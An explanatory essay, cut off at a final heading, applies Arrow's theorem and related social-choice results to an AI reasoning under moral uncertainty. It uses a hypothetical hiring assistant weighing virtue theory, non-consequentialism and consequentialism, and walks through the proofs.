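# Arrow's theorem and moral uncertainty in a single AI's judgment

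## Moral uncertainty and its likeness to an election

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. A person can have it without being uncertain about the facts, and vice versa. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she does not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

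An AI system can be in the same position. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes a content-moderation agent that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous war picture of a naked child. The agent lacks some facts, such as who will see the post. Even if it learned them all, it would still have to judge whether the child's dignity counts for more than the historical record, and moral theories disagree about this. It cannot wait for philosophers to settle the matter, because waiting leaves the post up, which is one of its two options.

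MacAskill and his co-authors think that nobody should be certain of one moral theory, because ethics is hard and equally careful people who have thought about it for years reach different views. They also cite a psychological finding that when people claim to be 98% certain of something, they are wrong about 30% of the time. That finding concerns humans, and we would need separate evidence to show that a given AI is overconfident in the same way. The argument from disagreement applies more easily to an AI, because it depends on the state of moral philosophy and not on who is reasoning.

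According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act under moral uncertainty. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, often when discussing abortion.

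Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that moral uncertainty matters to how people should act. They hold, with small variations, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about the facts, not on which principles she finds plausible. One of Harman's reasons is that otherwise ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, and give the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so Jane seems to make some kind of mistake if she orders the foie gras, even if animals in fact do not matter.

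Jane's case shows that moral beliefs can affect what it makes sense to do, but it is unusually easy because no view counts against the risotto. Whatever the content-moderation agent does will be wrong according to some theory that it takes seriously. An instruction to follow the true theory does not help an agent that does not know which theory is true.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and scale

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. An agent's credences in the rival theories it considers add up to 1, so an AI with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the greatest total wellbeing, has 0.4 left for the other theories. MacAskill and colleagues do not require the numbers to be exact, and they leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones an agent has or the ones it ought to have.

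The *choiceworthiness* of an option is how strongly a moral theory favours it. *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill's doctoral thesis (2014), gives an example. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same condition, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If she splits the drug, she almost cures the man and half cures each chimpanzee. This option's choiceworthiness is 99 if only the man counts and 199 if all three count. Giving the man everything would score 100 on the first view, and giving the chimpanzees everything would score 200 on the second. Splitting the drug is not the best option on either view, but MacAskill judges that Susan would be reckless to do anything else, because she would risk a large loss on one view to gain a single point on the other.

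That judgement needs a shared unit, and Susan has one because the man's health has the same value under both of her views. Many pairs of moral theories have no such unit, and some theories do not provide meaningful numbers at all.

An *ordinal theory* ranks options but gives no meaning to the size of the gaps between them. The standard example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to aid someone. MacAskill thinks it makes no sense to ask whether, for Kant, the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to aid. Scoring murder, lying and failing to aid as 1, 2 and 3 represents the theory just as well as scoring them as 1, 2 and 1,000, because only the order matters.

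Kant's theory may not fit even this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kantianism as sorting acts into those that satisfy Kant's supreme principle, the Categorical Imperative, and those that violate it. Two classes give much less information than a full ranking, though MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to handle both kinds of theory by the same method.

An *interval-scale theory* also fixes how large one gap between options is relative to another. Utilitarianism can do this through its verdicts on gambles. Suppose that saving person A for certain is, on this theory, exactly as good as an even chance of saving nobody or saving both B and C. Writing CW for choiceworthiness:

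CW(save A) = ½ × CW(save nobody) + ½ × CW(save B and C)

Rearranging gives

CW(save A) − CW(save nobody) = CW(save B and C) − CW(save A)

so the gap between saving nobody and saving one person is as large as the gap between saving one and saving two. The unit and the zero point remain free. If CW represents the theory, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The method works for any theory whose ranking of risky options obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. Many non-consequentialist theories may fail that test, MacAskill and colleagues note, because their defenders designed them to fit common-sense intuitions, and those intuitions sometimes break the axioms.

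An *intertheoretic comparison* compares the size of a gap between options' scores on one theory with the size of a gap on another. For example, a theory built on rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. MacAskill finds no intuitive answer as to which theory gives this choice higher stakes. The theories' rankings don't help, because the unit for each theory's scores can be chosen freely. Multiplying every utilitarian score by a thousand leaves utilitarianism's ranking of every option and gamble unchanged, but makes its apparent stakes a thousand times larger relative to those of the rights theory.

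Closely related theories can raise the same difficulty. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. One can read it as utilitarianism with more concern for the worse off or with less concern for the better off. Its ranking of options is the same on both readings, but the size of its stakes relative to utilitarianism's differs.

To average choiceworthiness across moral theories, weighting each by its credence, an agent needs both interval scales and intertheoretic comparisons. Several philosophers took the lack of them to defeat the whole enterprise. Edward Gracely concluded that one should follow the theory most likely to be right, because weighing rival theories against each other is meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues report that, in conversation, John Broome called the problem "devastating" and Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

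### Theories as voters

Elections suggest that the conclusion is too quick. A ranked ballot carries no information about how much more a voter likes her first choice than her second, and the people counting have no means of comparing the strength of her feelings with her neighbour's. They still declare a winner. Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of many people into one decision, and in the framework that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970, a rule takes in every individual's utilities (numbers that represent that person's preferences) and returns a single set of social preferences. MacAskill observed in his thesis that acting under moral uncertainty has the same form. The later book matches the parts of the two problems like this:

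| Social choice | Moral uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Moral theories |
| An individual's utilities | A theory's choiceworthiness scores |
| The rule that turns utilities into social preferences | The rule for acting under moral uncertainty |
| Utilitarianism, which adds up utilities | Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average |

Both entries in the third row are *aggregation rules*, procedures that turn several rankings or scores, with their weights, into one verdict. A *profile* is the full list of rankings that such a rule takes as input, one from each voter or theory.

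Social choice theorists ask whether the differences between a person's utilities are meaningful and whether they can be compared with the differences between someone else's. The same questions arise about moral theories. Voting theory deals, roughly, with the case where both answers are no, so an AI that has credence only in ordinal theories can use its methods, but it also faces its difficulties. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, MacAskill accepted that the analogy with voting brings a counterpart of Arrow's theorem, the proof that no voting system can have all of a number of highly desirable properties.

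MacAskill points out that the analogy is imperfect because voters usually count equally, whereas an agent may have a credence of 0.7 in one theory and 0.1 in another. He proposes weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it, much as a company gives its shareholders votes in proportion to their shares.

He regards the other difference as more important, and it is harder to repair. Social choice theorists generally assume that every individual supplies the same kind of information, but the theories that one agent takes seriously will often supply different kinds. An AI might have some credence in Kant's ethics, which yields only a ranking, some in utilitarianism, and some in a theory that values beauty as well as welfare. The last two may share a unit, since both value welfare. The rest of its credence might go to a rights theory in which the sizes of the gaps between options are meaningful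 but share no unit with the other theories. A voting rule that uses only rankings would discard the information about gap sizes in the utilitarian scores, while a rule that averages scores could not include Kant's ethics, which supplies none.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by letting the aggregation method depend on the information that each theory provides. This seems sensible, but someone, or the AI itself, must first classify the theories, which no election officer has to do. The disagreement over Kant shows that the classification is not always obvious.

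### A hiring assistant with three theories

"Hiring Decision", a case from MacAskill and colleagues, is small enough to work through by hand. In the original, a manager at a large sales company must choose among three applicants for one post. Here, an AI hiring assistant makes the choice instead. Applicant A, a single mother, has no other job open to her. Applicant B comes from a privileged family, left university recently and has a strong CV. Applicant C, a young black man from a poor background, could find work elsewhere. On qualifications alone, B comes first, then C, then A. The assistant knows all this but is unsure which of these attributes ought to matter, and it divides its credence among three views.

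The first is a form of virtue theory, on which the right act is the one that a person of good character would do. Hiring the single mother would be compassionate, and hiring purely to correct for disadvantage would be disrespectful to the person hired, so A comes first and C last. The second is a form of non-consequentialism on which the assistant should go by qualification for the role. The third is a form of consequentialism, which tells it to choose whatever brings the greatest benefit to society, and here C comes first. Writing ">" for "is more choiceworthy than":

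| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 0.3 | A > B > C |
| Non-consequentialism | 0.3 | B > C > A |
| Consequentialism | 0.4 | C > A > B |

All three theories are ordinal in this case, so the assistant has only their rankings and its credences to go on. The rankings are stipulated and could be disputed. For example, a consequentialist who believed that the most capable salesperson does society the most good would rank B first. But the case requires only three theories that rank the applicants in these ways.

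The assistant could also set its own credences aside, ask people whom they would hire, and combine the answers. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish this social aggregation from aggregation within an agent's own moral reasoning. Critics call social aggregation arbitrary because equally defensible ways of combining people's views give different results. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to follow. If an AI instead adjudicates, settling the disagreement by its own credences and reasoning, does it avoid the charge of arbitrariness, or does it face the same choice among rules, with moral theories in place of voters?

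## Arrow's theorem with moral theories as the voters

The simplest way for the hiring assistant to combine its three rankings is to compare the applicants two at a time and prefer whichever has more credence behind it. MacAskill and colleagues say that one option *beats* another when the agent thinks it more likely to be the more choiceworthy of the two. The assistant's credences (0.4 in consequentialism, 0.3 in each of the others) give these results:

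| Comparison | For the first applicant | For the second applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Virtue theory, consequentialism | Non-consequentialism | A beats B, 70 to 30 |
| B against C | Virtue theory, non-consequentialism | Consequentialism | B beats C, 60 to 40 |
| C against A | Non-consequentialism, consequentialism | Virtue theory | C beats A, 70 to 30 |

Each theory has a best applicant, but the assistant does not, because every applicant loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in voting in 1785, and social choice theorists call it a majority cycle.

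The cycle occurs whenever each of the three theories has less than half the credence. Only non-consequentialism ranks B above A, so A beats B if non-consequentialism has less than half. Likewise, B beats C if consequentialism has less than half, and C beats A if virtue theory does. If more study of ethics moved the assistant's credences to 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, the cycle would remain.

Many other cycles are possible. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) cites McGarvey's theorem that any pattern of pairwise wins and losses can come from some set of rankings, if the number of voters is odd. It is harder to say how often cycles would occur among moral theories. In elections, they become more common as the number of voters and options grows, if every profile is equally likely, but moral theories are not random rankings and often agree.

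People may fall into such cycles when they weigh several considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), experimenters had found that people's preferences often cycle when they compare options two at a time. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people preferred whichever option was better on more of their criteria, which amounts to a majority vote among each person's criteria.

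A different rule might avoid the cycle. Condorcet and his successors had studied voting rules one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties a good rule should have and asked which rules have all of them. In 1950 he published a proof that no rule does when there are three or more options.

### The five conditions

To apply the theorem to moral uncertainty, fix a finite list of theories, a credence for each, and at least three options. Each theory supplies a ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and nothing more, so theories that supply comparable gap sizes fall outside this framework. A rule takes in any profile of such rankings and returns one overall verdict. Writing R₁, …, Rₙ for the rankings of n theories and R for the verdict, the rule is a function f with

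f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = R

Arrow placed five conditions on f.

*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work for every possible profile. Three applicants can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three theories can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A single reasoner might want this condition because it often has to choose a rule before working out what each theory implies. For example, the assistant may not yet know whether consequentialism favours C or B, and a rule that worked only for some profiles might fail once the assistant found out. Susan Hurley objected that, unlike a voter, a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way.

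*Social ordering* requires the verdict to be a ranking. It must compare every pair of options, though it may declare ties, and it must be transitive: if x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. Credence-weighted majority fails this condition. The failure matters, for example, if the assistant compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C, so C gets the job. If it starts with B and C, A gets the job, and if it starts with A and C, B does. The hire therefore depends on the order in which the assistant opens the files, and nothing in the theories or the evidence justifies one order over another.

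The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for requiring a group to have the kind of consistency we expect of an individual. That criticism is much weaker here, because the assistant is an individual making its own choice.

*Weak Pareto* requires the verdict to rank x above y whenever every theory does. An agent in that position is certain that x is more choiceworthy than y, so ranking y higher seems hard to justify. Without the condition, a rule could return A > B > C whatever the theories' rankings.

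The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* discusses one kind of exception, in which people agree for incompatible reasons. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Conflicting factual beliefs can't produce agreement among the assistant's theories, because the assistant applies all of them to the same factual beliefs.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the verdict between two options to depend only on how the theories rank those two. Suppose the assistant realises that virtue theory ranks the applicants A > C > B, not A > B > C as it had thought. Virtue theory still ranks A above B, so if the other theories' rankings stay the same, the overall verdict on A and B must stay the same too. The condition lets a reasoner decide between A and B without first working out where each theory places C, or anyone else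 who might have applied.

Some of the usual arguments for independence do not carry over from elections. Rules that violate it let voters help their favourite by misreporting their other preferences. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this cannot happen when the voters are moral theories, so an agent under moral uncertainty need not worry about it. Arrow also argued that nobody can observe preferences among options that are not available, but an AI can often work out what a theory implies about an imaginary applicant, just as it does for a real one. Independence therefore has weaker support in one mind than in an electorate, and almost all the familiar rules for ranked ballots violate it.

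*Non-dictatorship* rules out a dictator, which in Arrow's sense is a theory whose strict rankings the verdict follows in every profile and for every pair. The agent's credence in the other theories can then make a difference only where the dictator has a tie. If consequentialism were the dictator, the assistant would rank C above B even though it thinks it 60% likely that B is more choiceworthy. For any fixed list of credences, Gracely's advice to follow the theory most likely to be right makes that theory a dictator. A dictator may be less objectionable among theories than among people, however.

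Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options, no f satisfies all five conditions, so every rule that satisfies the first four has a dictator. A cycle needs at least three options, so with only two, credence-weighted majority satisfies all five conditions, provided that no theory has more than half the credence.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, regardless of who or what supplies them. The *Social Choice Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists MacAskill's work on normative uncertainty among the theorem's applications. It adds that the theorem matters in each application only to the extent that Arrow's framework and conditions are plausible there.

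### How the proof works

The proof takes a rule that satisfies the first four conditions and shows that it has a dictator. It uses Arrow's idea of a decisive set, which *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh 2023) defines for voters. A set of theories is *decisive for x over y* if the verdict ranks x above y whenever every theory in the set does, however the other theories rank them. The set is *decisive* if it is decisive for every option over every other. A dictator is a theory that forms a decisive set by itself.

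Weak Pareto makes the set of all the theories decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating the argument leads to a decisive set with only one theory in it.

The first step is to show that a set which is decisive for one option over one other is decisive for every pair. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls this field expansion. Suppose that a set D is decisive for A over B, and consider any profile of this form:

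- Every theory in D ranks A > B > C.
- Every other theory ranks B above C, and may put A anywhere.

The verdict ranks A above B because D is decisive for A over B, and it ranks B above C by weak Pareto. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. Only the theories in D had to rank A above C, and the others could rank the two in any way. By independence, where the theories place B has no effect on the verdict between A and C. So the verdict ranks A above C in every profile where the theories in D do, which means D is decisive for A over C.

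A similar profile shows that D is decisive for C over B. Let the theories in D rank C > A > B, and let every other theory rank C above A and put B anywhere. Weak Pareto puts C above A, and D puts A above B, so C is above B. Again, only the theories in D had to rank C above B.

A set that is decisive for x over y is also decisive for x over z and for z over y. Repeating these steps shows that the set is decisive for every pair. For example, A over B leads to A over C, then to B over C, then to B over A.

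Field expansion rules out letting each theory decide questions on its own subject, though that might seem a sensible compromise. If the assistant lets consequentialism alone settle whether A ranks above B, then under Arrow's first four conditions consequentialism settles every comparison in which it ranks one option strictly above the other.

Dividing up authority can produce a cycle even without independence, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970 for individuals with rights over their private affairs. In the running case, suppose that the assistant drops virtue theory, lets consequentialism settle A against B, and lets non-consequentialism settle B against C. Consequentialism puts A above B, non-consequentialism puts B above C, and both theories rank C above A. Weak Pareto then requires the assistant to rank C above A too, which completes the cycle.

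The second step, group contraction, shrinks a decisive set. We divide a decisive set D of at least two theories into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and consider how the rule compares A and C when every theory in D₁ ranks A above C.

If the verdict then always ranks A above C, however the other theories rank them, D₁ is decisive for A over C and, by field expansion, for every pair.

If not, there is at least one way for the other theories to rank A and C so that the verdict puts C level with A or above it. Keep those rankings of A and C, and add B as follows:

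- The theories in D₁ rank B below A, and may put it above or below C.
- The theories in D₂ rank B below both A and C.
- The theories outside D may put B anywhere.

Every theory in D ranks A above B, so the verdict does too. Since the verdict also ranks C at least level with A, it must rank C above B. Only the theories in D₂ had to rank C above B. By independence, D₂ is decisive for C over B, and by field expansion it is decisive for every pair.

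So either D₁ or D₂ is decisive. The assistant begins with a decisive set of three theories, which it can divide into virtue theory and the other two. If virtue theory is decisive, it is the dictator. Otherwise the other two are jointly decisive, and dividing them leaves one decisive theory, which is the dictator. The proof shows that there must be a dictator, but which theory it is depends on the rule.

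### Why unequal credences do not help

Weighting the theories by credence does not avoid the result, because no step of the proof counts votes or assumes that theories have equal weight. Once the credences are fixed, every way of using them, whether as multipliers, thresholds or tie-breakers, is a function from profiles to verdicts, and Arrow's theorem covers all such functions.

Arrow did not require the rule to treat voters equally, a condition social choice theorists call anonymity, so giving the moral theories unequal weights does not avoid his result. May used anonymity in his 1952 theorem that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule meeting a short list of requirements. Arrow did not require the rule to treat the options alike either, so giving the assistant a standing presumption in favour of, say, the applicant with the fewest alternatives would not avoid the result.

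Under credence-weighted majority, a theory with more than half the credence decides every pair of options on which it has a strict preference, because the other theories together cannot outweigh it. If the assistant's credence in consequentialism rises to 0.52 and its credence in each of the other two theories falls to 0.24, C beats B by 52 to 48, C beats A by 76 to 24, and A beats B by 76 to 24. The cycle disappears, and the verdict is consequentialism's ranking, C > A > B. This verdict would stay the same however the other two theories ranked the options.

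If no theory has more than half the credence, credence-weighted majority has no dictator. It still satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, so by Arrow's theorem it must fail to produce a ranking for some profile. An agent using this rule either has a dictator or can reach verdicts like the one in the hiring case, and a small change in its credences can switch it from one to the other.

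### Giving up the full ranking

The assistant has to hire only one person, so it may not need a complete and fully transitive ranking. A weaker requirement, which social choice theorists call quasi-transitivity, applies transitivity only to strict verdicts. If x is above y and y is above z, then x must be above z, but ties need not carry over. Charles Plott showed that quasi-transitivity is enough to prevent the earlier problem, in which the job went to a different applicant depending on where the assistant started its comparisons.

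The *Pareto extension rule* meets this weaker demand. It ranks one option above another when every theory does, and otherwise declares a tie. Suppose again that the assistant has credence only in consequentialism (C > A > B) and non-consequentialism (B > C > A). Both theories rank C above A, so the rule does too. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the rule ties B with both A and C. Quasi-transitivity permits this combination, although a full ranking could not contain it.

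Quasi-transitivity blocks the group contraction step. If C is at least level with A, and A is above B, it no longer follows that C is above B, because C and A might be tied. Field expansion still works, since it uses only strict verdicts. The rule can now avoid a dictator, but Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that it must have an *oligarchy*, a group of theories such that when all the members rank x above y, the rule does too. Each member also has a veto, meaning that if it ranks x above y, the rule cannot rank y above x.

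If two sets of theories are decisive, so is their overlap. Suppose every theory in the first set ranks A above B, and every theory in the second ranks B above C. The verdict must then rank A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Yet only the theories in both sets had to rank A above C. With finitely many theories, taking overlaps repeatedly leaves one smallest decisive set.

Each member of that group has a veto. Suppose instead that member m ranks A above B but the verdict ranks B above A. Keep those rankings and add an option C that every theory ranks above B and every theory except m also ranks above A. Weak Pareto puts C above B, and B is already above A, so the verdict ranks C above A regardless of how m ranks that pair. The theories other than m would then form a decisive group. But every decisive group contains the smallest one, so m could not have been in the smallest one.

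Another way to weaken the requirements on the verdict is to keep full transitivity but allow some pairs to go unranked. This suits a reasoner who thinks some moral conflicts have no answer. John Weymark proved in 1984 that this also leads to an oligarchy. An example is the *Pareto dominance rule*, which ranks one option above another only when every theory does and leaves the remaining pairs unranked.

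Vetoes don't help the hiring assistant much. If all three of its theories have one, then for each pair of applicants, some theory blocks ranking the first above the second, and some theory blocks the reverse. All the applicants end up tied or unranked, so the assistant is no closer to knowing whom to hire. The size of a theory's credence makes no difference. Non-consequentialism, with a credence of 0.3, stops A from ranking above B, but it would do the same with a credence of 0.001.

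A smaller oligarchy gives more definite verdicts because it excludes some theories. If only consequentialism and non-consequentialism have vetoes, C ranks above A even though virtue theory ranks A above C. Sen had already shown that quasi-transitivity is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, and he remarked that people would not generally find his rule attractive. Gibbard's theorem shows that every other rule meeting these conditions is also an oligarchy.

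### Infinitely many theories

The proof of Arrow's theorem reaches a dictator because a finite set can be divided only finitely many times. But an agent might have credence in infinitely many theories. For instance, there is a version of prioritarianism for each amount of extra weight one could give to people who are worse off. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, some rules satisfy all five of Arrow's conditions.

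Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann later explained why by showing that, under Arrow's first four conditions, the decisive sets form an *ultrafilter*. This means that the set of all voters is decisive and the empty set is not, any set containing a decisive set is decisive, the overlap of two decisive sets is decisive, and whenever the voters are divided in two, one side is decisive. With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter consists of all the sets that contain one particular voter, and that voter is the dictator. With infinitely many voters, there are also ultrafilters with no such voter.

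Nobody can write such a rule down in the ordinary way. Eastaugh notes that the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that these ultrafilters exist without at least part of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. If the voters can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, weaker logical assumptions are enough, but an AI still could not compute the rule in every case. Eastaugh constructs a case that a computer program can describe completely, but in which any non-dictatorial rule satisfying weak Pareto and independence would supply enough information to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

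Kirman and Sondermann's result creates a further difficulty for moral uncertainty. Suppose an agent can number its theories and its credences in them add up to 1. Some finite group of theories must then have a combined credence of at least 0.999. If there is no dictator, no finite group is decisive, so the group of all the remaining theories must be. Those theories, with a combined credence of at most 0.001, would overrule the rest whenever they agreed with one another. The same argument works for any smaller positive number.

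## Whether Arrow's domain and dictatorship conditions apply within one mind

The proof of Arrow's theorem repeatedly relies on what the verdict would be if the theories ranked the options differently. This makes sense for voters. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, describes an elderly man, Bob, who prefers Labour to the Liberal Democrats and the Liberal Democrats to the Tories. If Bob had moved to the right in middle age, he might have ranked the three in the reverse order. It is much harder to see how consequentialism could have ranked the hiring assistant's three applicants differently given the same facts about them.

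Susan Hurley used this difference to argue that Arrow's theorem does not apply when moral values conflict in one person's deliberation. She made the argument in a 1985 article, "Supervenience and the Possibility of Coherence", and returned to the problem in her book *Natural Reasons* (1989). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of her argument is that a moral criterion cannot "change its mind" about given options, so a procedure for weighing moral reasons need not handle every possible profile. Supervenience is the principle that two options cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If consequentialism ranks C above A today and A above C tomorrow, something about the applicants or the effects of hiring them must have changed, so the assistant is choosing between different options.

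If Hurley is right, only one of the 2,197 profiles in the assistant's unrestricted domain is possible, and each of the others assigns at least one theory a ranking it could not have.

The assistant may still have to choose a rule before it has worked out the rankings, which was Arrow's own reason for the domain condition. But it already knows that utilitarianism will never rank an option above another that produces more total wellbeing. It could also work out the rankings first and choose its rule afterwards. The economist Serge Kolm gave a different reason for the condition: justifying a verdict involves asking what the verdict would have been if people's preferences had been different. This is a reasonable question about Bob, but if Hurley is right, it has no clear counterpart for a moral theory.

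### The same dispute about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued over the same point. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that two scientists can reasonably weigh these criteria differently. He concluded that no single algorithm for choosing theories is right. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated the criteria as voters. If Arrow's conditions apply to them, no algorithm is acceptable, whereas Kuhn thought many were. Okasha saw no reason to restrict the domain unless two criteria always trade off against each other, as they would if every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy.

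In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) replied with a small model he calls Toy Science. In this model, a theory is the set of possible worlds in which it would be true, and a body of data is also a set of worlds. The closer a theory's nearest world is to a world the data allow, the better the theory fits the data. A theory is as complex as the simplest world in its set.

Morreau takes the seven theories one can build from three worlds and ranks them by fit and simplicity. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven things, counting ties, so an unrestricted domain for two criteria contains 47,293² (about 2.2 billion) profiles. In the model, the data can be any non-empty set drawn from nine worlds, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible bodies of data and at most 511 profiles. The number is smaller partly because new data never change which theory is simpler, and partly because some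 rankings by fit are impossible. If theory S rules out every world that theory T rules out, and others too, then T fits any data at least as well as S.

Many versions of Arrow's theorem do not need an unrestricted domain, but Morreau points out that they typically still need three options that the criteria can rank in every combination of ways. A single criterion with a fixed ranking prevents this. In his reply, Okasha grants that the claim about simplicity seems right at first, but he treats it as a further question whether Arrow's domain condition therefore fails. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) takes up the debate again.

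Moral theories are more like simplicity than fit, because fit depends on data that could have been different. The nearest thing to data in the hiring case would be facts about the applicants, such as whether A has another job offer, but a full description of the option "hire A" already includes those facts. Once the options are fully described, all three moral theories have fixed rankings, so Hurley's argument is stronger for moral theories than Morreau's is for science, where at least one criterion can vary.

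### An impossibility theorem for one profile

Arrow's critics in welfare economics had made a similar point about people. Paul Samuelson argued that a society needs an ordering only for the preferences its members actually have. In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered with impossibility theorems for a single preference profile. These theorems replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called *single-profile neutrality*.

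Write x Rᵢ y for "theory i ranks x at least as high as y", and x R y for the same relation in the overall verdict. Neutrality requires that, for any options x, y, z and w, if every theory i satisfies

x Rᵢ y if and only if z Rᵢ w, and y Rᵢ x if and only if w Rᵢ z

then the verdict satisfies

x R y if and only if z R w, and y R x if and only if w R z.

Neutrality requires that if every theory ranks x against y the same way it ranks z against w, the overall verdict on the two pairs is the same. It compares two pairs of options within a single profile, whereas independence compares the same pair across two profiles.

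The theorems also require varied options. A set of options is *rich* if, for every combination of ways in which the theories could rank three options, it contains three options that they rank in those ways. Three applicants are far too few, but the assistant's theories also rank every other applicant it might see, and a general-purpose AI will face many other kinds of choice. Morreau proves that, if the number of criteria is finite and the options are varied enough, any neutral rule that satisfies weak Pareto and always returns a ranking has a dictator. His version allows several profiles, but the argument also works with one.

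Here is the argument for the assistant's three theories. Rich options include pairs on which the theories divide in each of these ways:

| Theories that favour the first option | Theories that favour the second option | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Second option, by weak Pareto |
| Virtue theory | Non-consequentialism, consequentialism | Depends on the rule |
| Virtue theory, non-consequentialism | Consequentialism | Depends on the rule |
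| All three | None | First option, by weak Pareto |

Somewhere down the table, the verdict must stop favouring the second option. Suppose the rule favours that option when only virtue theory disagrees, but not when non-consequentialism disagrees too. By neutrality, the rule must then do the same for every pair of options that divides the theories in either of these ways.

Now take any two options X and Z such that non-consequentialism ranks Z above X. The other two theories may rank them in any way. Because the options are rich, there are three options X′, Y′ and Z′ such that every theory ranks X′ against Z′ just as it ranks X against Z, and in addition:

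- Virtue theory ranks Y′ above both X′ and Z′.
- Non-consequentialism ranks Z′ > Y′ > X′.
- Consequentialism ranks Y′ below both X′ and Z′.

Virtue theory and non-consequentialism favour Y′ over X′, so the verdict ranks Y′ at least as high as X′. Only virtue theory favours Y′ over Z′, so the verdict ranks Z′ above Y′. By transitivity, Z′ is above X′, and by neutrality, Z is above X. The verdict therefore follows non-consequentialism whenever that theory has a strict preference. If the verdict had changed at another row, the same reasoning would have made another theory the dictator.

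Credence-weighted majority is neutral and satisfies weak Pareto. With the assistant's credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it gives the results assumed in the argument, with virtue theory losing 30 to 70 alone and winning 60 to 40 together with non-consequentialism. It avoids a dictator only because it does not always produce a ranking. If virtue theory and consequentialism both rank X′ above Z′, then Z′ beats Y′, Y′ beats X′ and X′ beats Z′, which is the cycle from the hiring case with new options.

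The economist Aanund Hylland warned that a dictator in a single profile may be harmless, because one person can happen to be on the winning side of every issue. When the dictator is a moral theory and the set of options is rich, this is no longer a coincidence, because the verdict follows the dictator even on some pairs of options that every other theory ranks differently from the dictator.

### When the options are not varied enough

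Some lists of theories cannot produce this variety. The proof needed non-consequentialism to rank three options one above another, but a theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, as Kant's may, has only two ranks. If all the agent's theories are of this kind, credence-weighted majority never cycles. The credence in theories that favour X over Y, minus the credence in theories that favour Y over X, equals the credence that X is permitted minus the credence that Y is permitted. So the rule ranks options by how likely they are to be permitted, and a ranking by a single number is always transitive.

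Some subjects have the same effect. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to give away 0%, 10% or 50% of its owner's income. One view (credence 0.3) prefers smaller gifts to larger ones, a second (0.3) ranks 10% first, then 0%, then 50%, and a third (0.4) prefers larger gifts. In a credence-weighted vote, 10% beats 0% by 0.7 to 0.3 and beats 50% by 0.6 to 0.4, and 0% beats 50% by 0.6 to 0.4, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of people always yields a ranking when the options lie along one scale and each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite point in either direction. The same is true of credence-weighted majority voting, provided that no group of theories has a combined credence of exactly one half.

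The three applicants cannot be arranged along such a scale, because the option in the middle never comes last, and each applicant comes last on one theory. In principle, an AI could check whether its theories and options are of one of these favourable kinds before relying on majority rule. A general-purpose system would have to repeat the check whenever it took a new theory seriously or met a new type of decision.

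### Whether an agent can reject neutrality

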